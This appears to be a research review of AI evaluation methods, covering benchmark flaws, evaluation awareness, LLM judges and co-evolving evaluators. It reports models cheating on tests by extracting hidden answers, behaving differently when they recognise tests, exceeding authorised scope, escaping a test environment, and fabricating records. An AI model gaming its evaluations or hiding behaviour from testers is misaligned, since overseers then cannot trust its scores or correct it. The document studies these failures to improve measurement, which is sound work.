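In the runs with fixed rules, the marking accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap. The effect of different capabilities was indistinguishable from zero on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. So the providers hardly responded to the switch, and an evaluator could have predicted most of its effect by re-marking the same models.

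Feedback still played a role, because the providers had been responding to the benchmarks throughout the run. At the start, the six providers averaged 0.45 for reasoning and 0.43 for knowledge, so moving credit between the two made little difference. By the end, the providers had shifted their research spending to follow the benchmarks, and their capabilities had become uneven. Dave and colleagues got the direction right on all 13 benchmarks when they did the re-marking with the final capabilities, but got three wrong when they repeated it with the starting capabilities.

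Feedback therefore mattered mostly before the switch, by determining which capabilities the new weights would reward. An evaluator who used old models to plan a private test could expect a gap to shrink and then see it widen. Checking one benchmark at a time would also be insufficient, because the other benchmarks affect what providers are good at. When the simulation's initial benchmarks included a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules, though the gap for Instruction Following still did.

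A statistical model predicted 97% of the variation in the changes from starting conditions alone. This figure doesn't measure how much the feedback adds, so it doesn't show that the simulation is unnecessary. The researchers had fitted the model to simulated runs, so its predictions already reflected how capabilities grow. Most of the variation was also between benchmarks, whose differences in weight stay the same in every run.

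The small response to the switch may be partly due to the rules. Providers that follow them can't see whether a test is public or private, although surprising scores can change their beliefs about its weights. The language models can see the label and reason about it, and the researchers did not separate the two effects in those runs. The direction of change was the same in both kinds of run for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, but both use the same scoring formula, so this match is not evidence for the formula.

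Dave and colleagues say their simulation doesn't predict any real market. They chose the benchmark weights themselves rather than fitting them to data, and every score and gap depends on those weights. The simulation is mainly useful for suggesting what to check. For instance, before making a benchmark private, an evaluator could score current models on the public and private versions and see which scores rise. To learn whether the new scores reflect customers' needs any better, the evaluator would also have to ask the customers.

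### Evaluators correct themselves

The history of SWE-bench Verified is a real example of the first half of the evaluator path, in which a system's behaviour leads evaluators to change how they score it.

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older set and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Models' results had raised suspicions, because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

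OpenAI examined 138 problems from a coding benchmark that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One problem asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests required a new function called get_annotation, a name that did not appear in the problem, so a correct solution with any other name would fail. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark could be much lower. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%.

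OpenAI used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark's problems. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem. Prior exposure and overly narrow tests made each other worse, because a model that had seen the original code could pass a test that rejected other correct solutions. The code is public, and developers may have collected it simply because it is useful training data, so these results don't prove that anyone was gaming the benchmark.

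OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that failed every broken task could have scored only about 70%, so the leading model must have passed some of them. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes. In other cases, a model could have remembered or looked up the original solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

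OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. But others found similar problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person who audited the whole set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Epoch AI chose to repair its own benchmark, FrontierMath, whose problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026, it announced on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time the corrected version appeared in June, Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems, corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. All but 12 of these are private. Secrecy protects the problems from leaking into training data, but it also means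 few outsiders can check them. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, so the problems aren't equally private for every developer.

### Comparing scores across revisions

Correcting a test usually makes its scores more accurate, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. When Epoch revised Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, reducing the total from 50 to 43. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the original 50 problems, or 40%, and failed all seven that Epoch later removed. If four of its answers that were marked wrong are right under the corrected key, its score rises to 24 out of 43, or 56%, without any change to the model.

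If a newer model solves 26 of the 43 problems (60%), it has solved only two more than the older model did on the same version of the test. Comparing its 60% with the older model's original 40% would make the improvement look like 20 percentage points.

The remedy is to score old and new models on the same version. An evaluator can re-mark the old answers if the revision changed only the answer key, but has to run the old model again if it changed a question. That may be impossible once the developer has withdrawn the model. Epoch calculated new scores for a selection of notable models. According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, on the news aggregator Backlist, Epoch reported that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

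Rankings can also survive a change of benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), in which Scale AI introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that the same four models led as on SWE-bench Verified, but with much lower scores. A revision may therefore matter little to a buyer who wants the best current model, but it makes it harder to measure how fast models are improving, because the old and new scores aren't directly comparable.

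Some changes that make benchmark scores hard to compare are easy to miss because the benchmark keeps its name. Epoch AI runs only 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, and in February 2026 it made major changes to the software that models use to work on them. A model's scores from January and March could differ because of the software changes alone.

The way evaluators look for errors in a benchmark can also favour particular models. Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 problems. The evaluators examine only the first model's failures, find ten flawed problems and remove them. The second model had solved those ten, perhaps because it happened to choose the names the tests expected. The first model now scores 80 out of 90, or 89%, and the second scores 70 out of 90, or 78%. They might score equally again if the evaluators also examined the second model's failures. Examining only failures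 also misses tests that accept wrong answers, since models usually pass those.

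## AI systems that take part in their own evaluation

The last section described how people adapt, with developers training for benchmarks and evaluators repairing them. A language model can also take part in its own evaluation, in four ways.

| What the model does | Example | Contract that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test | It takes more care because the files look made up | Environment: the test no longer stands in for ordinary use |
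| Exploits a flaw in the scoring | It finds the expected answer in the test software and copies it | Task: a pass no longer shows that the model can do the job |
| Supplies the judge | A copy of the model marks its essays | Evaluator: equally good essays may get different marks |
| Helps build the test | It writes the questions | Evaluator: the candidate may have had access to the test material |

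None of these failures requires intent. A model can learn to behave differently when text looks like a test, pass a weak test by accident, or give higher marks to familiar phrasing. Intent matters more for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, because a model that searches for loopholes may also do so in real work, while one that found a loophole by luck may never find another.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of that model, distinguishes *verbalised metagaming* from *oversight gaming*. Verbalised metagaming is written reasoning by the model about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Oversight gaming occurs when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean.

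### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real chats and coding sessions, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether it came from a test. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

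Because the researchers asked the models directly, they treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking a model afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test while answering. The real sessions also came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

Another method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning. Li and colleagues cite two such results from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of one set of test runs, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts are lower limits on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

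Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether six openly available models recognise evaluations without saying so. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity between the two as a detector. At the best layer, it separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7 in every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark questions contained no sign of awareness. The detector may also have picked up other differences, since benchmark questions rarely read like chats.

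Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also describes awareness of tests and grading as "significant, and not always verbalized". For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge model score evidence from the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of test transcripts contained signs of awareness linked to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The 43% and 41.1% figures come from different methods, so they don't show which model is more aware.

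### When recognition changes behaviour

A model's scores would remain valid even if it recognised every test, provided it still behaved as usual. If it behaves differently, the scores describe only its behaviour under test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real, and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests. If it recognises every test, it will misbehave in 1% of tests but 9.55% of real cases.

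| | Model recognises 80% of tests | Model recognises 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in the test | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| Misbehaviour in real use | 9.55% | 9.55% |

The second model's score is almost twice as good, but the model is no safer to use. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) raises this possibility about one of the company's own results. Extra training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information from 13% to 0.4%, but the company warned that better recognition of tests could have affected the result.

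Experiments can separate the two explanations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed awareness of being tested inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then misbehaved more in some scenarios designed to tempt it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice instead added a line to a prompt telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single test environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

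Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' responses to warnings and restrictions in a safety test with their responses in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

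Models' success seemed to depend more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the data, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen tested this directly, telling models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose substantially raised or lowered their success rate. The line that peralice added to the prompt also hinted at the purpose, so peralice's result may be compatible with theirs.

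The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to compare models even though it gave the wrong rate.

Other evidence suggests that awareness often has only a small effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which the gap in compliance exceeded 1% in only five. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports "only modest behavioral effects". But we can't infer the size of the effect in a newer model from either result. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

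One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which a new model continues real conversations stripped of identifying details. This removes many of the clues that the model is being tested, but OpenAI notes that a model working with tools may still spot inconsistencies in the simulated replies.

### One model, three time horizons

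In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. It measures task difficulty, unlike the optimisation and evaluation horizons in earlier sections, and is not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). To estimate it, METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

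METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate for Sol depended on how it scored the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
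|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

A small invented example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length.

| Human time | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If cheating succeeds |
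|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Under the first rule, the success rate drops below 50% at a task length between one and four hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the rate falls to 50% at 16 hours, but only two runs remain at that length. Under the last rule, the rate never falls to 50%, so the estimate is longer than the longest task.

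Evaluators can count runs in which a model cheats as failures, count them as successes, or discard them. Counting them as failures measures how often the model finishes a task within the rules. This may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures how often it passes by any means. Discarding them gives a fair estimate of honest ability only if the model, without cheating, would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the estimate is too high. All three methods count undetected cheating as success.

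METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

Sometimes evaluators can remove the flaw and rerun the task. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that a group of agents had reached 11 answers on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have penalised the model for eight problems it could solve.

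Rates of cheating vary widely between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports figures from the testing company Gray Swan, covering 25 scenarios, that range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate could mean that a model is honest or that it recognises the test. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of peralice's environments, but cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

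A model can also leave the test environment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating did this and affected Hugging Face, an outside company. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded that scope in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions in Astra's system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

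### When the judge is a relative

Developers often use a language model to grade answers, since people would take far too long to read them all. For example, OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 public conversations, then used one of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, to check the replies for 19 kinds of problem.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to give its own answers, or those of related models, higher marks than they deserve. A single judge can't reveal it, because its own answers may really be better. The usual solution is a crossed design, in which every model marks every other model's work. Here is an invented example with marks out of ten:

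| | Answers by A | Answers by B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 |
| Judge B | 7 | 7 |

A gives itself a two-point lead over B, while B scores the two equally, so at least one judge favours its own answers. The table doesn't show which, since A may really be two points better and only B biased. Averaging their scores gives A a one-point lead but doesn't remove any bias they share, such as a preference for long answers. Detecting a shared bias requires scores from a source that doesn't have it.

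Li and colleagues had six models each judge about 50 real-use transcripts from every model. The judges gave transcripts from their own family an average score of 0.498 for looking like a test, compared with 0.521 for those from other families. Scores depended much more on which model wrote the transcript, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most realistic. This is good evidence that the judges had little self-preference in that task. But the task was to label transcripts as tests or real use, and a model that does this fairly could still favour its own style when marking essays.

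Anthropic treats a model's role in its own evaluation as part of the reliability of the company's safety assessments. The system card for Mythos 5 includes a self-preference evaluation and Claude's review of the assessment. A developer that finds a bias in the judging model can update it, but the updated model's scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of its research they do, and disclosed that it had done so. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it introduced an R&D Automation Index, according to which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If the models rated both months in the same way, they can't just have credited Claude with a fixed share of other people's work, because the February figure would have been higher. But a change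 in the raters, or in how Claude describes its work, could have raised the August figure.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports an outside estimate from METR that put the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and potentially up to three. This supports the claim that AI was doing substantial work there, but it can't be used to verify the 26% figure, because a tool can double a team's speed without leading any of its projects.

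### Models that build tests

Developers also use models to write and maintain tests. Anthropic reports that its staff used Mythos 5 to translate prompts for safety evaluations and to strengthen the software that runs tests of agents, among other tasks. OpenAI gives auditor agents a large amount of computing power to look for misbehaviour. An auditor changes a task, watches how the model responds and adapts its next attempt. When the auditors expose a gap in the existing tests, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a fixed test from it.

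The case for using AI systems to test related models is strongest when failures are rare or tests quickly become outdated. OpenAI's auditors found models that used other people's credentials to complete a task and fabricated records to replace lost data. An ordinary sample of use may never include such failures, and the consequences could be serious if they first occurred in real use. People would also struggle to invent enough realistic situations for each new model. However, a related auditor may share the model's blind spots, so the test will miss failures that neither recognises.

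In part of the GPT-6 Astra evaluation, attacker models wrote prompts meant to get past the model's safety training. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had held out when generating training data. This is one possible check on whether Astra had learned to resist only the attackers it trained against, since it should then have done worse on that half. The holdout doesn't rule out weaknesses that the attackers share. It also doesn't make the comparison with older models fair, because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains those models' low scores.

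Developers can also have people check a random sample of a judge's passes and fails, use a judge from another company, or compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. None of these checks requires developers to stop using their own models, but they still choose what to publish.

Outside evaluators can help, although their independence varies. Gray Swan says it funds its own public assessments and keeps editorial control. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

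## Evaluators that are updated along with the system

A developer who updates an AI judge can't compare its new scores directly with its old ones, but a judge that stays the same may become too lenient to distinguish between models as they improve. Suppose a judge passes 60% of one model's essays in January and 70% of another's. By June both models have improved, and the judge passes 99% of the essays from each, so the developer can no longer tell which model is better. A stricter judge might pass 40% of the first model's essays and 55% of the second's, which would let the developer tell them apart again.

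A fixed evaluator eventually stops distinguishing good systems. If the evaluator changes freely, though, scores from different versions can't be compared, and if it changes in response to the system, it could also come to reward whatever the system already does. One compromise is to change the evaluator only at planned times and to check each change against an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with trusted answers.

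*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) applies this compromise to AI agents that improve themselves. In one control run, an AI writer produced research papers and one AI reviewer judged them throughout. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to score the writer, so its verdicts could not guide further improvement.

### How the search works

The Red Queen Gödel Machine is named partly after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Red Queen Gödel Machine relies on test scores instead of proofs. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 proposal that species have to keep evolving because the species around them do. He named the idea after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

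The search begins with one *workspace*, a folder of code for several agents. In the research-paper experiment, a writer drafts papers, a reviewer accepts or rejects them, and a meta-agent edits the code and instructions of all three. The underlying language model stays the same. Each edit produces a new workspace, and the program keeps them all in a family tree. It then repeats these steps:

1. It freezes the reviewer for a period called an *epoch*.
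2. During the epoch, it creates and tests workspaces, using the frozen reviewer to score the writers.
3. At the end of the epoch, it tests the frozen reviewer and its challengers from the family tree on the anchor.
4. It replaces the reviewer only if a challenger has a higher cautious estimate of accuracy.
5. After a replacement, it erases the scores that the old reviewer gave.
6. It lets the total number of evaluations double before the next check.

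Freezing the evaluator within each epoch keeps comparisons fair. If a lenient reviewer scored one writer's paper and a strict reviewer scored another's, the difference in scores might have nothing to do with the papers. Freezing also means that guarantees for searches with a fixed goal still apply during that epoch.

During the epoch, the program divides its budget between creating workspaces and testing them. In most of the experiments, it creates a new one whenever the tree holds no more than N^0.6 workspaces, where N is the number of evaluations so far. After 1,000 evaluations, the tree holds about 63. The program chooses which workspace to edit using the scores of all of each workspace's descendants. A better tool for searching files, for example, may not raise a workspace's own score but may make later edits more successful. The program usually picks a promising line but sometimes tries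 another.

The anchor for reviewers is a set of 100 human-written papers whose decisions are known, half of them accepted. Without it, the search might favour a reviewer that accepts everything, since that would make every writer look good. Such a reviewer gets only 50% of the anchor papers right.

The cautious estimate makes it harder for a challenger to replace the current reviewer after a few lucky judgments. Suppose the current reviewer has judged 85 of 100 anchor papers correctly and a challenger has judged five out of five. The program compares the accuracy that each exceeds with 95% probability. If all accuracies are treated as equally likely at the start, this is about 78% for the current reviewer and 61% for the challenger, so the current reviewer stays. In a July 2026 blog post about the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues say that the program promotes a challenger only when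 the challenger is fairly sure to be better. This is slightly too strong, because once both reviewers have judged all 100 papers, a challenger that got 86 right replaces a current reviewer that got 85 right, although that difference could easily be luck.

To see why the program erases old scores, suppose the old reviewer accepted 90 of writer A's 100 papers. A stricter reviewer then accepts three of A's next ten papers and five of ten from a new writer, B. If the program kept the old scores, A would lead by 85% to 50%, but erasing them puts B ahead by 50% to 30%. The program keeps scores that didn't depend on the old reviewer, such as each workspace's accuracy on the anchor. In a control run without erasure, the ranking of workspaces hardly changed after a reviewer was replaced (its correlation with the earlier ranking stayed at 0.90 or above), whereas with erasure it changed permanently.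 It is less clear that erasure led to better reviewers, because reviewers from runs with and without it had similar accuracy on the anchor.

Replacements become rarer because recomputing erased scores takes many evaluations. If the program had to repeat all its earlier evaluations after every check, checks after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192 evaluations would add 16,383 evaluations to a search of 12,288. Checking after every evaluation would add about 75 million. The actual program repeats fewer evaluations because it retests an old workspace only if the search returns to it.

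Scores from different epochs still aren't comparable. The best workspace's score usually falls when a stricter reviewer takes over, even though its code hasn't changed. Iacob and colleagues therefore have to test the finished agents on something else to find out whether the search has worked.

### Small gains in coding and proofs

In the October version of the paper, the main benchmark is DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. It already has trusted tests, so the co-evolved evaluator, an AI code reviewer, only supplements them. Iacob and colleagues compared the resulting coder with one from a similar search that used only the tests. They withheld 28 tasks from both searches.

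| Reasoning effort | With code reviewer | Fixed evaluator | GPT-6 Astra without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82.1% | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Medium | 85.7% | 78.6% | 76.8% |
| High | 85.7% | 82.1% | 83.0% |

At low effort, the lead of 82.1% over 75.0% is a difference of two tasks, 23 solved compared with 21. At high effort, the lead is one task. With one search for each method and so few tasks, this could be luck. The search with the reviewer also used more tokens to find its best coder, 587 million compared with 429 million.

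On Polyglot, a set of shorter programming exercises, the new method solved 119 of 166 held-out tasks and the fixed-evaluator search solved 116. The July post reports that on coding tasks the new method used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the best earlier method. It attributes the reduction to the reviewer, which needs only one query, whereas a full test runs the coder through the whole task. The DeepSWE figures show that the new method doesn't always use fewer tokens.

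The results for mathematical proofs are weaker. Three AI graders gave marks out of seven to proofs of 20 Olympiad problems. One of the graders came from the same search as the new prover.

| Prover | Mean mark | Mean without the project's own grader | Proofs with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0% |
| Best prover from the new search | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3% |

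When its own grader's marks are excluded, the new prover no longer scores higher than the hand-built system, and it produced fewer perfect proofs. That grader gave it full marks on 60% of problems, while the other two gave it full marks on 45% and 40%. The grader could be biased towards the prover, but it also agreed best with human marks on a separate set of proofs, so its higher marks may be accurate. A prover that the new search found earlier scored 3.73, the same as the prover from the fixed-evaluator search.

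To test whether replacing the grader helps, Iacob and colleagues repeated the proof experiment with a different model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The prover scored 3.60 with the full method (95% interval 2.55 to 4.67) and 2.64 without replacing the grader (1.74 to 3.55). This supports the method, but the intervals overlap considerably, so it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

### Who judges the papers?

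The largest reported gain is in paper writing, where no automatic test can provide a trusted score. Each writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers decided which to accept. The October paper gives the same results as the July post:

| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-evaluator search | New writer, similar search cost | Best new writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's reviewer | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Published reviewer from an earlier project | 12% | 43% | 40% |
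| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| The project's own reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Mean of all four | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| Mean without the project's own reviewer | 25.7% | 42.0% | 43.7% |

With all four reviewers, the new writers' acceptance rates are 1.78 and 1.86 times the older writer's. The improvement remains without the project's own reviewer, though the ratios fall to about 1.64 and 1.70. However, the best new writer took about five times as much searching as the older one.

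The size of the gain depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. The published reviewer accepted the new writers' papers more than three times as often as the older writer's, while the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted them only about 1.3 times as often. All four reviewers preferred the new writers, but the average of 1.78 doesn't describe any one reviewer well.

All the judges are AI systems, and no human reviewed the papers. The writers may have learned to do better research or to write what AI reviewers like.

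### Correcting a reviewer that favours AI-written papers

The fixed-evaluator search produced a reviewer that accepted 45% of human-written papers and 64% to 86% of AI-written ones, depending on the AI writer. Iacob and colleagues treat the difference as self-preference and adapted the search to correct it.

When the program replaces a reviewer, it collects the AI-written papers that the outgoing reviewer accepted. In the next epoch, it rewards challengers for rejecting those papers as well as for matching the human decisions on the anchor. A challenger can't win by rejecting everything, because it would get half of the anchor wrong.

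| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human-written papers | 84% | 80% |
| Human-written papers accepted | 42% | 32% |

The corrected reviewer accepted 29% and 31% of the papers by the two new writers, close to its rate for human-written papers. But it reached similar rates partly by becoming harsher on the human-written papers. The original decisions had accepted half of these, or 50. The figures imply that the corrected reviewer rejected about 19 of those 50, compared with about 12 before the correction.

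Equal acceptance rates also don't prove equal standards. If the AI-written papers were worse, a fair reviewer would accept fewer of them. The correction treats every accepted AI paper as a mistake, even if it was good, so it could teach a reviewer only to recognise AI writing. The corrected reviewer's instructions include a rule not to be swayed by fluent writing alone, which is some evidence that it learned something more useful.

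In the panel, the 86% acceptance rate counts in favour of the best new writer, but in the analysis of bias it counts against the reviewer. Both interpretations could be partly right, but only people who read the papers could say how much of the 86% comes from quality and how much from favouritism.

### Testing against ancestors

In the 1990s, researchers who simulated competing species had similar trouble measuring progress. If predators and prey both improve, the predators may catch as many prey as before, so their score stays flat, as it might if neither side had improved.

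*Tracking the Red Queen* (Cliff and Miller, 1995) proposed a test that can tell these cases apart. At the end of a run, the researcher makes the best individual from each generation compete against the best opponents from earlier generations. These earlier opponents no longer change, so they provide a fixed standard.

Here is an invented example with a writer and a reviewer. Generation 1 of the writer fills its papers with equations, and the reviewer learns to reject them. Generation 2 switches to long lists of experiments, the reviewer learns to reject those and forgets about equations, and generation 3 goes back to equations. Each writer gets 80% of its papers past the reviewer of its own generation. The ancestral test shows whether generation 3 is any better:

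| Reviewer judging the generation 3 writer | If the writers are cycling | If the writers are improving |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 3 (current) | 80% | 80% |
| Generation 2 | 20% | 90% |
| Generation 1 | 80% | 95% |

Agents can cycle through the same strategies because they only have to beat their current opponents. A strategy that stops working disappears, the opponents lose their defence against it, and it works again. According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), who study competitive co-evolution in simulated agents, this was the most common outcome of experiments up to then. They distinguish progress against current opponents (local), past opponents (historical) and new opponents (global). Earlier experiments had shown no long-term global progress, although a later comparison of four training methods found one method that achieved it.

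An ancestral test measures only historical progress. In one set of experiments, agents that trained against a stored collection of past champions improved more steadily than agents that trained without it but lost to them, having become good at beating a particular history of opponents.

The anchor makes it harder for reviewers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine to cycle, because a challenger normally has to do better on the same human-written papers. The correction for AI-written papers protects less against this. As published, the algorithm replaces each collection of accepted AI papers with the next, so a later reviewer could start accepting papers that use an earlier writer's tricks. Iacob and colleagues could check for this by having every past reviewer judge the final writers' papers and the final reviewer judge papers from every past writer.

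### Benchmarks that change in rounds

In a *dynamic benchmark*, researchers alternate between collecting data and fitting a model, for instance by adding examples that the latest model gets wrong. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove that this can improve models at first but can stall after only three rounds. They also study a hierarchical design, in which the data collection and model fitting steps depend on each other in more complex ways than in a single sequence. This design guarantees more progress but is much harder to run. The proof does not show that simple sequences usually stall, but it does mean that adding harder examples each month does not guarantee continued improvement.

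*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents CUA-SEE, a system that changes a benchmark while the agents being tested stay fixed. The agents operate ordinary software such as spreadsheets and web browsers. CUA-SEE starts with 100 existing tasks and rewrites them over four rounds, using records of how agents performed. It also updates the *verifiers*, programs that check whether an agent has completed the task. The virtual machines, the scales for rating difficulty and the procedure for checking new verifiers don't change.

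The same five agents averaged 60.6 points in the first rewritten round and 47.5 in the fourth, so the tasks must have become harder or the verifiers stricter. The average attempt also grew from 27.4 to 39.3 steps, which suggests that longer tasks explain at least part of the drop in scores. On 400 attempts by one agent, the verifiers agreed with human judges 84% of the time.

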